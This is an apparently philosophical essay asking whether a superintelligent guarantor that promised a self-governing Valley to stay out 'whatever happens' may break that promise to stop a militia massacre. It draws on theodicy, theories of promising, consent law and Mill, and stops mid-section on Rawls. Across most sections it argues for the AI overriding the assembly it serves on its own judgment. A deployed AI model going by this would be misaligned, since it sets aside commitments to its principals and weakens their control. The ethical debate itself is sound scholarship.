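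Critics distrust the bill's supporters as well as their figures. Evangelical missionaries led the campaign, and Segato suspects that farming and mining interests want to open up indigenous land. FPA's *Resumo Executivo* records that the farm caucus in Congress backs the bill, although that does not prove its motive. Survival International objects in *The Muwaji Law* that relatives could face prosecution for not reporting a pregnancy in a vaguely defined "situation of risk". Andrade and Carvalho found no sign that Congress had consulted the peoples affected, which an international convention requires.

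The mistrust has lasted. Senado Federal's *Senadores lamentam oposição de fórum indígena a diligência em terra ianomâmi* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yanomami and Ye'kwana leaders opposed a visit to their territory by members of the Senate's human rights committee, chaired by Alves, who is now a senator.

Segato opposes the bill but does not defend the killing of newborns. She argues that every people contains dissent and changes its customs by arguing about them. At a hearing in 2007, Valéria Payê said that the women of her people had ended infanticide some thirty years earlier, without a law from Congress. Segato fears that a punitive law could lead people to embrace a fading custom as part of their identity. She still wants the state to stay involved, partly because contact with outsiders has made some village leaders more powerful. She wants it to protect free discussion inside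 the village, especially between the powerful and the weakest members.

This is a good argument against sending police into villages, but a newborn cannot join the discussion and may die before the adults finish it. Accepting that risk is easier to defend if coercion would break up the community or cause more deaths than it prevented. A superintelligence might save a child much less intrusively than the police could, for example by finding another family willing to take the baby. Segato reports that relatives and neighbours already do this in some communities.

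In the Valley, her argument supports intervention. The militia has ended the discussion by killing some of the people taking part. An outsider whose job was to protect the weakest members' place in that discussion would first have to keep them alive.

### Whose self-government?

Suppose most of the Valley's other 92,000 residents approved of the massacre. A majority can decide many things that a minority hates, such as taxes or the language of the schools, and the minority can try to reverse them at the next election. The 8,000 can't try to reverse this decision because they will be dead. Letting the killing continue respects the majority's power over the victims, but it does not let the whole community govern itself.

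The majority may not approve of the massacre, either. A few thousand armed men can terrorise 100,000 people, and many residents may be hiding their neighbours or waiting for someone to stop the militia. If so, standing by does not even respect the majority's wishes. The 92,000 would lose some independence if the guarantor intervened, but not much if it left immediately afterwards.

### The anthropologist who watches

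The futurist David Wood compares a superintelligence observing humanity to an anthropologist who witnesses child sacrifice. The comparison is useful because anthropologists usually have good reasons not to intervene. Segato says that researchers in Brazil generally avoided even mentioning infanticide, because a published report could bring the police and more missionaries to a village.

An anthropologist who tried to stop a sacrifice might be killed, might have misunderstood the ritual, and would probably never be able to return. None of this applies to the guarantor, which is in no danger and understands what it sees. But outsiders who felt superior have often done terrible harm in the name of saving children, and a superintelligence has more grounds for feeling superior than they had. It should therefore be slow to override people whose beliefs about life and death differ from its own.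 The victims in the Valley, however, are hiding in cellars and do not hold a belief that makes the killing acceptable to them.

Catholic missionaries who met the Suruwaha around the end of the 1970s decided not to interfere directly in their lives, and worked to protect their land from invaders. According to Segato, the missionaries still kept up a vaccination schedule. Even a policy of leaving people alone can include saving their lives when this is easy.

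### Earth as a control group

Iain M. Banks imagined a larger version of the anthropologist's choice in his novella *The State of the Art* (1989). The Culture is a rich interstellar civilisation in which machines called Minds, far more intelligent than people, make most of the important decisions. One of its ships reaches Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, a human member of the expedition, is appalled by what people do to one another and wants the Culture to step in. Her colleague Dervley Linter loves Earth as it is and wants it left alone. The Culture decides to leave Earth uncontacted as a control, so that it can compare Earth with the planets where it intervenes.

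This reason is stronger than it first seems. The Culture interferes with many societies and believes that this does more good than harm, but it can check only by leaving some societies alone. A guarantor responsible for hundreds of territories would have the same problem. If it intervened in all of them, it might not notice that its help was making people passive or reckless.

Medical researchers also need control groups, but they ask patients for consent, and they stop a trial early if the treatment is clearly saving lives. Nobody asked the 8,000 or anyone else on Earth for theirs. The guarantor doesn't need an experiment to learn that a militia without working rifles will kill fewer people. At most, it needs to learn how rescued communities develop over decades, and it could learn that by rescuing the 8,000 and watching what followed.

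### A God who could easily prevent it

The longest debate about a being that could prevent atrocities at no cost to itself is about God. James Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), argues that a good, all-powerful God cannot exist in a world with the atrocities that people commit. Sterba had spent twelve years in a religious order and became an atheist only after he began applying ethics and political philosophy to the problem of evil. He proposes three "moral evil prevention requirements", which in simplified form are:

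1. Prevent the horrendous consequences of immoral acts when this is easy and violates nobody's rights.
2. Do not permit such consequences merely to give people benefits that they would morally prefer to do without.
3. Do not permit them to provide benefits that could be provided in countless unobjectionable ways.

Sterba argues that a good God would always meet these requirements, and that nobody would then suffer the consequences of genocide. Since people do suffer them, he concludes that no such God exists. The requirements are much less demanding than a rule to prevent all suffering. The philosopher William Hasker, in a comment on the publisher's page for Sterba's book, calls them "fairly weak and thus plausible".

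Without a promise, the guarantor plainly violates the first requirement, because it can easily prevent the massacre and nobody has a right to massacre people with a working rifle. One reply to Sterba is that such requirements may not apply to God at all, but *What Can God Do?* (2022) disputes this. A guarantor that reasons about right and wrong and makes agreements with people can hardly claim to be exempt from morality. Several other replies accept that moral requirements bind God but argue that he has good enough reasons to permit evil.

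### Free and responsible choice

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argues that people are deeply responsible for one another only if they can seriously hurt one another. An older brother is not really in charge of the baby if his parents secretly prevent every injury. Similarly, a God who stopped all serious harm would leave people with only trivial choices.

Sterba can reply that a just state does not protect murderers' free will by letting them kill, since murder destroys the victim's freedom. God could also leave people free to plan a murder and pull the trigger, and prevent only the death. The guarantor could do almost the same by disabling the rifles. The militiamen would still have chosen to kill, and their neighbours could still judge them for it.

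A guarantor that stops only massacres would still leave the Valley's residents countless chances to help or hurt each other. They could also learn in advance when it would act, just as people learn when the police will. One reasonable objection to a God who prevents every injury is that people would stop taking evil seriously, or never learn which acts are dangerous, if attempts at murder always failed. The same objection has much less force against this guarantor.

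The value of responsible choice therefore gives the guarantor a reason to leave most wrongdoing to human beings. It would excuse standing by at a massacre only if people needed the power to commit massacres in order to be responsible. Most people never have that power, and nobody thinks this leaves them with only trivial choices.

### Reasons beyond human understanding

Another reply, called sceptical theism, is that people cannot expect to see God's reasons. A small child cannot understand why her parents let a doctor hurt her, and the gap in understanding between God and an adult is much larger. If God had a good reason for permitting a genocide, people would probably not see it, so not seeing one is weak evidence that there is none.

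The residents of the Valley might think the same way about a superintelligence. It can foresee consequences that they cannot, so some of its decisions may look wrong to them but still be right. But sceptical theists usually have other grounds for believing that God is perfectly good. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a machine, and a malicious superintelligence would also say that its reasons were beyond human understanding.

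The guarantor cannot use this reply in its own deliberation, because what humans can understand does not affect whether it has a reason to let the massacre continue. If it has one, that reason is its defence. The guarantor could at least try to explain it, as parents talk to a frightened child in a hospital even though she will not understand the diagnosis.

The reply also undermines the duty to rescue in general. If people cannot tell whether a massacre serves some greater good, a passer-by cannot tell whether a drowning child's death does, yet the passer-by should still rescue the child. Some sceptical theists answer that people must act on the reasons they can see. If the same rule applies to the guarantor, the guarantor should stop the massacre unless it can see a reason not to.

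### No minimum amount of evil

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), tries to explain why God might permit even an atrocity that serves no purpose of its own. Suppose God wants human beings, who have separated themselves from him, to see what that separation means, and they would not see it if he prevented every horror. The argument rests on two claims:

1. If God permitted no horrors, his purpose would fail.
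2. If permitting some large number of horrors, *n*, would serve the purpose, permitting *n* − 1 would serve it just as well.

If the second claim held for every number, it would lead step by step to zero and contradict the first. The same puzzle arises about how many grains of sand make a heap. Van Inwagen concludes that there is no smallest number of horrors that would be enough. God has to draw a line somewhere, and wherever he draws it, he will permit some horrors he could have prevented without defeating his purpose. Similarly, a ten-year prison sentence would deter criminals just as well if it were a day shorter, but a legislature that kept removing a day would end up with no sentence.

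The guarantor could use this argument if it had a purpose that required it to permit some massacres, but preserving the Valley's independence does not require that. Many communities have governed themselves for centuries without massacring anyone, so a guarantor that prevented every massacre and nothing else would barely reduce the Valley's independence. Since the first claim is false in the guarantor's case, it can choose to permit no massacres.

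Van Inwagen's point is more useful for deciding where intervention should start. The guarantor should probably not break up every brawl, and no exact number of victims turns a crime into an atrocity. If it acts only when at least fifty people are in danger, the relatives of forty-nine victims can fairly call that threshold arbitrary. But some arbitrary threshold may be unavoidable, and 8,000 deaths are well above any reasonable one.

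### Compensation and the rights of a creator

Many theists also believe that God can make up for suffering after death. *Sterba's Logical Problem of Evil* explains the idea by describing horrendous suffering as a finite part of an infinite life. Marilyn McCord Adams developed a related view in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999). She thinks that God can give each victim a closeness to him so valuable that, even with the horror, the victim's life is a great good to the victim overall.

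The guarantor cannot compensate the dead. It could pay their relatives, but it owes the rescue to the people the militia is about to kill, and paying a son does not compensate his murdered father. If the guarantor could rebuild the 8,000 from detailed recordings of their brains, and the rebuilt people really were the same people, the massacre would be less terrible, but they would still have gone through the terror and pain of being hunted.

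Compensation also does not justify letting someone suffer for no reason. A factory owner who sees a worker's hand caught in a machine must press the stop button, however generous the insurance is. Theists therefore need a further reason why God permits the suffering, and the guarantor needs one for standing by.

Swinburne thinks God's authority matters too. Parents may let a child suffer somewhat for the child's own good or a sibling's, when a stranger would have no right to. Swinburne argues that because God gives people far more than their parents do, God has a correspondingly greater right to let them suffer. The guarantor did not create the 8,000, and human beings built the guarantor. Even if it had created them, the comparison with parents would do little to justify standing by, because parents have no right to let one of their children kill another.

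## Whether a promise to allow a wrong is binding

If neither the Valley's independence nor the reasons that theists give God can justify standing by, the guarantor's only remaining justification is its promise. Suppose that without the promise, it would have had a duty to rescue the 8,000. The promise might override that duty. If it doesn't, the guarantor ought to stop the massacre, but it still matters whether the promise has any force that morning, because that determines whether the guarantor wrongs the assembly by saving the minority.

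Promises are a strange source of duties because people seem to create a duty just by declaring that they have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Hume comparing this to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. Many philosophers still accept that people have this power. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that a promise gives the other party temporary authority over one part of the promisor's conduct. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, argues against the view that people have this power by nature. Others think promises bind because they raise expectations, or because promising is a useful social practice.

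Choosing among these theories is unlikely to solve the guarantor's problem. Scanlon, who bases promises on expectations, holds that people must do what they have assured someone they will do, unless that person releases them or they have "some special justification". Saving 8,000 lives looks like a special justification if anything does. Liberman (2020) notes that philosophers widely accept that a more important duty can override a promise, but they disagree about wicked promises. Liberman thinks a promise to drive the getaway car in a robbery is wrong to make but still counts as a promise, while others think such words bind nobody.

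### Giving away a liberty one does not have

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius compared promising to giving away property. In a passage from 1625 that Owens (2016) quotes in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Grotius says that someone who promises to do something gives away part of his liberty. It follows that no promise can oblige people to do what is "in itself unlawful", since they never had the liberty to do it. Applied to the Valley, the argument is:

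1. To make a promise is to give away part of one's own liberty.
2. Nobody can give away a liberty they do not have.
3. The guarantor has no liberty to let 8,000 people die when it could easily save them.
4. So the guarantor has not bound itself to let them die.

The third premise only repeats the assumption that the guarantor would otherwise have a duty to rescue. The weakness is in the first two, which seem to rule out too much. If people could promise only what they were free to do, nobody could be bound by two conflicting promises. Thomas Hobbes accepted this and held that an earlier promise makes a later one void. But suppose a woman promises to have lunch with a friend, and then promises to help John move house at the same hour. John cannot move without her, so she probably ought to help him, although she promised the lunch first. She still owes her friend an explanation, and Owens concludes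 that both promises bind her.

Two recent defenders of the theory, Seana Shiffrin and Gary Watson, therefore hold that a promise to do something wrong in itself, such as murder, is void, but that two conflicting promises can sometimes both be valid.

It is hard to say which acts are wrong in themselves. Owens points out that security firms empty bank vaults and surgeons stick knives into people without doing anything wrong. Someone who recruits a bank robber would usually be delighted to learn that the money was free to take, so the robber promised to get the money, and robbery was only the expected way of getting it. The guarantor's promise is even harder to classify, because it promised to stay out of the Valley, and staying out is not wrong on almost every day of the year.

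Shiffrin and Watson could reply that the promise binds the guarantor on ordinary days but lapses when keeping it would mean allowing a massacre. That result is sensible, but it depends on how much harm keeping the promise would do that day, not on the kind of act promised. They would then have to explain why smaller wrongs, such as letting down the friend at lunch, don't also make a promise lapse.

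### The assembly's fault

According to Owens, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a promise to do wrong is void if the person who accepted it was at fault for doing so. On her view, a promise to take part in a terrorist plot is void for this reason. But if a man promises to lend a friend a book that turns out to belong to someone else, the promise still binds him, even though he could keep it only by stealing, because the friend had no reason to suspect that the book wasn't his. Watson endorses the same approach.

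Owens objects that people can often accept a promise innocently even when they know that keeping it will wrong someone. Suppose a student badly needs a book that its owner has already promised to a friend. She asks the owner to promise it to her instead, and he does. How he deals with the friend seems to be his problem, and his promise to the student seems valid.

This objection is good when the wrong is a broken promise about a book, but less convincing when the wrong is killing. An assembly member who accepted the guarantor's promise knowing what the militia planned could not say the details were the guarantor's problem.

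On Thomson's view, whether the promise is valid also depends on what the assembly had in mind. If its members knew of the plan, the promise is void and the guarantor may rescue the 8,000 without breaking its word, but if they never imagined a massacre, the promise is valid. The minority is in equal danger either way, and it would be strange if the assembly's innocence left the victims worse protected. Thomson can avoid that conclusion because she agrees with Hart that people can have an obligation to do something they ought not to do. An innocent assembly would have a claim to the guarantor's keeping its promise, but the guarantor should still save the 8,000.

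### Three marks of an obligation

Hart saw no contradiction in saying that someone has an obligation to keep a promise and ought not to keep it. Owens develops this idea by describing three marks of an obligation:

1. It makes sense to do something simply because one is obliged to do it.
2. An obligation excludes some considerations from a conscientious person's decision. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend doesn't weigh the attractions of a later invitation.
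3. Guilt is generally an appropriate reaction to breaking an obligation, and so is blame. The person who broke it can ask for forgiveness.

Owens then tests a wicked promise against these marks. A man has promised to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. He would be wrong to go, but it would make sense for him to go just because he gave his word, and to ignore the danger to himself. If he stayed at home, he might well feel both guilty about letting his accomplices down and relieved that he didn't take part. Owens concludes that the promise binds the driver, although he ought to break it. Margaret Gilbert and John Searle go further and think that all such promises are valid simply because they are promises, which leaves open whether anyone should keep them.

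Shiffrin explains the driver's guilt differently. In her view, he did wrong when he made the promise, because he presented himself as taking on an obligation that nobody could take on. This holds even if his accomplices were not deceived.

Owens replies by changing the story. The accomplices notice that the driver is a coward and release him from his promise before the robbery. He ought to be relieved, because he can no longer wrong them by failing to turn up. But he has already misrepresented his powers, and the release doesn't undo that. So the wrong he has been spared must be a different one, which could only be breaking the promise.

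This reply is strong but perhaps not decisive. Once the accomplices release him, they stop counting on him, and he might be relieved about that even if his promise was void. People can feel bad about disappointing someone who had no right to their help. Owens answers that people feel much worse about disappointing expectations they raised by a promise. Similarly, in the Valley, the guarantor would plausibly have one less reason to hesitate if the assembly released it as the first shots were fired.

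### What can a promise rule out?

The second mark matters most in the Valley, because a promise never excludes everything. Suppose the man who has promised to go on holiday with his friend injures himself just before they leave. The promise did not exclude injuries, so if this one is serious enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds him, and his friend has no complaint. Suppose instead that the injury is slight, but together with the attractions of another holiday it justifies breaking the promise. Owens thinks the man still wrongs his friend, because the promise did exclude those attractions.

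So if the promise excluded massacres from the guarantor's deliberation, stopping one is a justified breach that wrongs the assembly. If it did not, the promise stops binding when the killing starts, and the guarantor wrongs nobody by acting. The words "whatever happens" suggest that the promise did exclude massacres, but some things may be impossible to exclude, however a promise is worded.

Owens's account of military orders supports such a limit. A soldier ordered to commandeer a private vehicle may reasonably set aside his doubts and obey. But no reasonable soldier ordered to kill a large number of innocent civilians could regard the justification as none of his concern. A guarantor that watches a militia kill civilians, and could stop it, differs from the soldier because it would not be doing the killing, but it could hardly regard the killing as none of its concern. If promises have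 this limit, the guarantor's promise does not bind it that morning, as Grotius would have said, and we don't need a list of acts that are wrong in themselves to reach that conclusion.

Owens does not go that far. He thinks promises bind because people value having authority over one another's conduct for its own sake, and not only because it makes life more predictable. The residents of the Valley have an unusually good reason to want some authority over a superintelligence. But Owens grants that some acts may be so abhorrent that there is no such value in being able to oblige anyone to do them. Letting a militia kill 8,000 people, when stopping it would be easy, is plausibly such an act, since it is hard to see what value residents could find in having the authority to require it.

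### A promise needs a point

Riedener and Schwind reach a similar result in *The Point of Promises* by considering what promises are for. They argue that a promise binds only if there is some other reason, which they call the promise's point, to do the promised thing for the other person's sake. Promising gives this reason more weight and protects it against competing considerations, but it cannot create a reason where there was none. For instance, Leo promises a model ship to Karen, who collects them. If she loses interest in ships and wants this one for firewood, he no longer has to give it to her.

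Riedener and Schwind think that no promise is unconditional, even if someone solemnly promises to keep it "whatever happens". For example, a woman may vow never to have another partner, no matter what, for the sake of a trusting marriage. She is no longer bound by the vow if her wife then destroys all trust by having one affair after another.

The guarantor's promise was meant to let the people of the Valley govern themselves without fear of a superintelligence. A massacre does not remove that purpose altogether, since the other 92,000 residents still have something to gain from being left alone. Riedener and Schwind therefore need a further step, which they illustrate with an example. Theo is applying for a job, and his friend Uma promises to kill Vincent, a rival applicant. The murder would help Theo, but Uma's duty not to kill prevents her from counting this as a reason, so her promise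 has no reason to strengthen. Helping Theo find work is still a legitimate aim, however, so the promise obliges Uma to give him the best permissible substitute, such as proofreading his application.

Critics could fairly object that this step assumes the point in dispute, that an earlier duty defeats the promise. Riedener and Schwind add it to their theory as a natural assumption. The idea of a substitute still helps us work out what remains of the guarantor's promise. The guarantor has no duty to let the minority die, but it should protect as much of the Valley's independence as it can. It should disable the weapons and leave rather than stay to appoint a new government.

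No such duty remains if the purpose of the promise was immoral. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Ted and Rachel know that Josh will ask to borrow their car on Friday, and that they will owe him the favour. To escape this, Ted promises Rachel to take the car to a garage on Wednesday, although nothing is wrong with it. Riedener and Schwind think this promise creates no duty. The same would be true if the guarantor had promised to stay out because it was tired of protecting the Valley, or if the assembly had asked for the promise so that it could act freely against the minority.

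### Escaping a duty by promising to breach it

Henry Sidgwick gave a general argument against trick promises like Ted's in *The Methods of Ethics*. If immoral promises were binding, people could escape any duty by promising not to fulfil it, which he called "clearly absurd". For example, a debtor could escape his debt by promising his brother never to repay the bank. Sidgwick applied the argument to omissions as well as acts, so it covers the guarantor.

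The argument proves that a promise cannot simply cancel other duties, but not that an immoral promise has no force. Owens defends the view that the debtor has obligations to both the bank and his brother, and ought to repay the bank.

Sidgwick also saw that promises sometimes change what people ought to do. Someone who has promised all his spare money to an undeserving friend should not give it to a deserving hospital, even if he might have had a duty to prefer the hospital before he made the promise. It is less clear whether a promise to a friend could take priority over a good education for one's children. Sidgwick admitted that the limits are obscure.

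Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, uses the example of a university dean to show how troubling this power is. Dean Baker can pay for one temporary teacher. If the Classics department gets the money, it will hold a fair search and hire her cousin, but other departments need the money more. Smith gives the Classics appointment a moral value of 2 and an appointment elsewhere 8. The table shows how a promise changes the calculation, first if keeping it adds 10 and breaking it subtracts 10, and then if keeping it adds nothing.

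| What Dean Baker does | Keeping adds 10, breaking subtracts 10 | Keeping adds 0, breaking subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises Classics the money and gives it to Classics | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Promises Classics the money and gives it elsewhere | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Promises nothing and gives Classics the money | 2 | 2 |
| Promises nothing and gives the money elsewhere | 8 | 8 |

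In the middle column, Baker does best to promise the money to Classics and keep her promise. Morality would then require her to make a promise whose only purpose is to help her cousin. Smith avoids this by adopting the rule in the last column, where Baker does best to promise nothing and give the money to a needier department. If a lifeguard promises a mother to do all she can for a drowning child, the promise makes it worse to give up early but doesn't make the rescue any better.

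Smith does not solve the whole problem. If Baker makes the promise anyway, she must then choose between 2 and −2, and ought to give Classics the money. Smith suggests that anyone who dislikes this result could deny that a wrongful promise like Baker's is binding, except where people have come to rely on it.

In *Promising to Do Wrong*, Lin also doubts that breaking a promise always makes things worse. In one example, Sandra promises her secretary that she will shop on Saturday, but she innocently mixes up the days and shops on Sunday, which hardly affects the secretary. Lin also discusses Earl Conee's reply to Smith. Conee gives no weight to keeping or breaking a promise in itself and looks at people's motives instead. On that view, a guarantor that broke its word out of concern for the victims would have little to regret.

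### The arithmetic with 8,000 lives

Lin shows that the result depends on how much a promise weighs. Suppose one option is worth 8 and a rival is worth 10. Keeping a promise to choose the first adds the promise's weight to that option, and breaking it subtracts the same weight from the rival. A promise worth 5 makes the totals 13 and 5, so the first option becomes the better choice. A promise worth 0.5 makes them 8.5 and 9.5, so the rival remains better. In general, let *g* be the gap between the two options before the promise, and *p* the weight of the promise. The promise reverses the choice when 2*p* is greater than *g*, or, if only breaking it counts, when *p* is greater than *g*.

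Suppose an empty barn is burning in the Valley, putting out the fire has a value of 2, and breaking the promise has a value of −10. If nothing else counts, intervening has a value of 2 − 10 = −8 and staying out has a value of 0, so the guarantor should let the barn burn. This is the result the promise was meant to produce, because the assembly wanted to be left alone even when a superintelligence could be of some use.

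In the massacre, *g* is 8,000 lives. The promise would justify standing by only if breaking it were worse than 8,000 deaths, or worse than 4,000 if keeping it also counted in favour of standing by. Even if breaking it were as bad as ten deaths, intervening would be better by the equivalent of 7,990 lives. Ten is far too high, since the guarantor would then have to let nine children drown in a pond rather than break the promise.

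Defenders of the promise might answer that the guarantor made it to a whole population, so each of the other 92,000 residents counts as a separate promisee. For the total harm to equal 8,000 deaths, the breach would have to be as bad for each of them as about 0.087 of a death, or roughly a 9% chance of being killed. Few people would accept such a risk to make someone keep a promise to them. This calculation leaves out any damage to trust in the guarantor elsewhere, which is a different kind of harm.

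It does matter to the sums whether the promise is void or only outweighed. If the guarantor had made the same promise to ten billion people, and breaking it wronged each of them only a millionth as much as a death would, the total wrong would equal 10,000 deaths, and the promise would outweigh the rescue. It is hard to believe that the 8,000 could lose their claim to rescue because enough people far away had received the same promise. Someone who thinks the promise binds could deny that tiny wrongs add up in this way, but it is simpler to say that a promise to allow a massacre has no weight.

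Lin keeps the two problems apart for much the same reason. Giving money to Classics is acceptable in itself and becomes wrong only because something better is available. Philosophers dispute whether a promise to steal or murder gives any reason at all to do it. Standing by at a massacre is more like theft or murder than like a slightly unfair budget.

Smith accepts that no promise could make a truly heinous act right, but also thinks it can be right to promise something second best. For example, another dean promises the chemistry department three new posts to attract an excellent head, although English and history need them more. The appointment does the university so much good that the dean was right to make the promise and ought to keep it. The guarantor's promise may also have been right to make, if it gave the Valley years without fear. But those years have already passed by the morning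 of the massacre, and intervening cannot undo them.

### Does it matter that the guarantor promised to do nothing?

Nearly all the examples in this debate are promises to do something, such as rob a bank or kill a rival. The guarantor promised not to act, and such promises are usually easier to justify. People are largely free not to help others, so by Grotius's test they have plenty of liberty to give away. A doctor who promises her family never to work on Sundays gives up many chances to help patients, but hardly anyone would call her promise void. The moral objection to a promise to stand by is also weaker than the objection to a promise to kill, as Foot and Quinn would agree.

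But the hospital example is less helpful to the guarantor than it looks. If the donor broke his word and gave the money to the hospital, his friend would lose it. In a more painful case from Owens, someone promises a life-saving drug to one group of patients and then discovers that it could save more people in another group. If he breaks his promise, the first group will die. If the guarantor breaks its promise, the assembly loses only one second of being left alone.

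Members of a swimming club, annoyed by a lifeguard who intervenes too often, might make him promise never to enter the water. If a member swims out too far and starts to tire, the promise gives the lifeguard some reason to wait and see. But it gives him no reason to stay on the bank if one member holds another's head under. In both cases he would keep the promise by staying out of the water, but he may let adults risk their own lives, not let one of them drown another.

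Omissions therefore complicate the question mainly where the duty to help leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much to give. A promise can settle that choice, as it does for the donor. The guarantor has no such choice about saving the 8,000, because nobody else can save them and the rescue takes a second. If saving them is a strict duty, the guarantor was no more free to promise not to save them than to promise to commit a murder.

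### What the guarantor would owe the assembly

Suppose the guarantor disables the weapons and the assembly demands to know why it broke its promise. On almost any view, it owes them an explanation. Even if the promise never covered massacres, the residents have arranged their lives around that promise and need to know what else the guarantor might do. Owens says that even someone who misses lunch with a friend to keep a more important promise owes the friend an explanation, and perhaps a free lunch.

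An apology is harder to justify. Owens holds that a person with a good reason for breaking a promise should not be blamed, even by the person who was let down, but may still feel guilty and ask for forgiveness. This is convincing in the drug case, where the patients who were promised the drug have lost their lives because the promisor changed course, and regret alone seems too little. In the Valley, however, the guarantor would be asking the assembly to forgive it for saving 8,000 of the assembly's own people. A member who had accepted the promise in good faith could reasonably answer that there was nothing to forgive, and one who had wanted the militia to be free to act as it liked would have no right to an apology.

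The guarantor does owe an apology for making so sweeping a promise. It told the residents that it would stay out whatever happened, when it should have known that it could not rightly do so. Shiffrin's account of the getaway driver fits this fault well, even if Owens is right that it does not explain everything about the driver. The guarantor claimed to give the assembly an assurance that it had no power to give. It owes the apology to the minority at least as much as to the assembly, because the promise put the minority in danger.

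The superintelligence should also keep the rest of its promise to the Valley. Once the killing has stopped, it no longer has a reason to break the promise, and it should stay out again.

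## Who has the authority to give up protection from massacre

The case against keeping the promise depends on the guarantor having a duty to rescue the 8,000. If those people had given up their claim to be rescued, the guarantor would have no such duty, and nothing would conflict with the promise. A defender of the guarantor can therefore argue that the Valley asked to be left alone, but the assembly made that request, and the people hiding in cellars may never have agreed to it.

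### Two duties to different people

If Anna promises Ben a lift to the airport, Ben can release her from the promise. He cannot release her from the £50 she owes Carla, because that debt is not his to cancel. In the Valley, the guarantor owes its promise to the assembly (the promisee) and owes rescue to each person the militia is killing (the claim-holders). The assembly can release the guarantor from the promise, but not from its duty to rescue the victims, unless the victims gave the assembly that power. A victim who wants no help also cannot release the guarantor from its promise to the assembly.

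This fits Hart's view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the rights a promise creates are limited to the parties. The assembly gained some authority over what the guarantor does, but none over what the guarantor owes to anyone else.

The guarantor may have made its promise to the residents as well as to the assembly. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman notes that a politician's campaign promise might be an offer to the voters as a whole or to each citizen separately. If the guarantor promised each resident separately, a woman in a cellar can release it from its promise to her, but not from its promises to her neighbours. If it promised only the assembly, she cannot release it at all. In either case, she has not given up her claim to be rescued.

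### A signature from every adult

The guarantor's inaction would be much easier to defend if every adult in the Valley had signed a declaration refusing its help, even against a murderer. Competent adults can refuse to be saved. In 1979 a car accident in Ontario left Georgette Malette unconscious. She had a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. Her doctor, David Shulman, gave her transfusions because he thought she would die without them. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him for battery, although he may well have saved her life. A signed declaration might bind the guarantor in the same way that the card bound Shulman.

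In *On Liberty*, however, which came out in the same year as his essay on intervention, Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery. He thought that the principle of freedom could not require anyone to be "free not to be free", because we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and people who sell themselves into slavery use one choice to give up all the later ones.

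The main difference between the two cases is whether people can change their minds. Malette could have asked for blood at any time while she was conscious. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. But patients who have the capacity to decide can withdraw it by saying so. It also does not apply if something has happened that the patient did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision. A slave cannot withdraw from the slavery contract. The residents' declarations resemble Malette's card if residents can withdraw them, but are otherwise closer to the slavery contract, because an old signature would count against a living person's plea.

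A victim who calls for help therefore takes back her refusal, even if she had predicted that fear would make her beg and asked the guarantor not to listen. People do sometimes want others to ignore what they say later. Liberman mentions Odysseus, who bound himself to his ship's mast because he knew the sirens' song would weaken his resolve. But the song misled Odysseus about what was good for him, whereas the woman in the cellar understands what the militia will do to her. Hobbes wrote that a person "can never abandon" the right to defend their own life. He meant self-defence rather than help from others, but calling for help may be the only way someone trapped in a cellar can still defend herself.

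The signatures also don't cover anyone who was a child at the time or was born later. In a 1944 case about a nine-year-old girl who sold religious magazines in the street, the US Supreme Court said that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but may not make martyrs of their children. Judges order transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses for much the same reason. If a quarter of the 8,000 are under eighteen, 2,000 of the people the militia is hunting could not have signed.

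When these children grow up, the assembly might say that they accept the agreement by staying in the Valley. Hume answered this kind of argument by comparing it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The same problem affects adults who signed. A woman who had to sign or lose her home, with nowhere else to go, has not made the sort of choice that Malette made.

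### Votes and representatives

A community of 100,000 people will probably never agree unanimously on anything, so the assembly might rely on a majority vote. Majorities do sometimes reduce everyone's protection, as when a town votes to close its fire station and the residents who voted against it have to live with the greater risk. But after that vote, a passing stranger with a hose may still put out a fire, and a child trapped upstairs still has a claim to be rescued. The guarantor is like the stranger, since its help requires no taxes and no fire station.

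John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that a legislature can have only the power its people were able to give it, and that none of them had the power to destroy another person's life. The outvoted minority may have to accept the result on many questions about the guarantor, such as whether it should run the hospitals, but losing a vote does not remove their claim to be saved from murder. Those who voted for the agreement are like the people who signed, and can change their minds when the militia arrives. Children had no vote, and some residents can't leave to escape the result.

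If the assembly's representatives signed instead, their authority to do so depends on what the residents authorised. A lawyer can settle a client's claim for less than it is worth if the client has agreed. But general authority over public affairs does not extend to every personal claim. A member of parliament, for example, cannot refuse a heart operation on a constituent's behalf. Residents who voted for other candidates gave the assembly even less authority. Representatives can act for children, as parents do, but only to protect the children's interests. They cannot act for an adult who can speak for herself and is calling for help. If she had nowhere to go, they cannot justify doing so by saying that she could have moved away.

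The guarantor cannot excuse itself by saying that it took the assembly's word. Treaty law usually protects this kind of reliance. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), a state whose own law did not allow it to agree to a treaty can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. An assembly that gives up other people's protection from massacre is exceeding its authority about as plainly as possible, and a superintelligence cannot claim that it failed to notice.

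### What everyone would have agreed to

Perhaps everyone would have agreed to the promise before knowing whether they would be victims or killers. The American philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea, the "veil of ignorance", to ask which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society. The method can include dissenters, children and people not yet born, because anyone behind the veil might turn out to be one of them.

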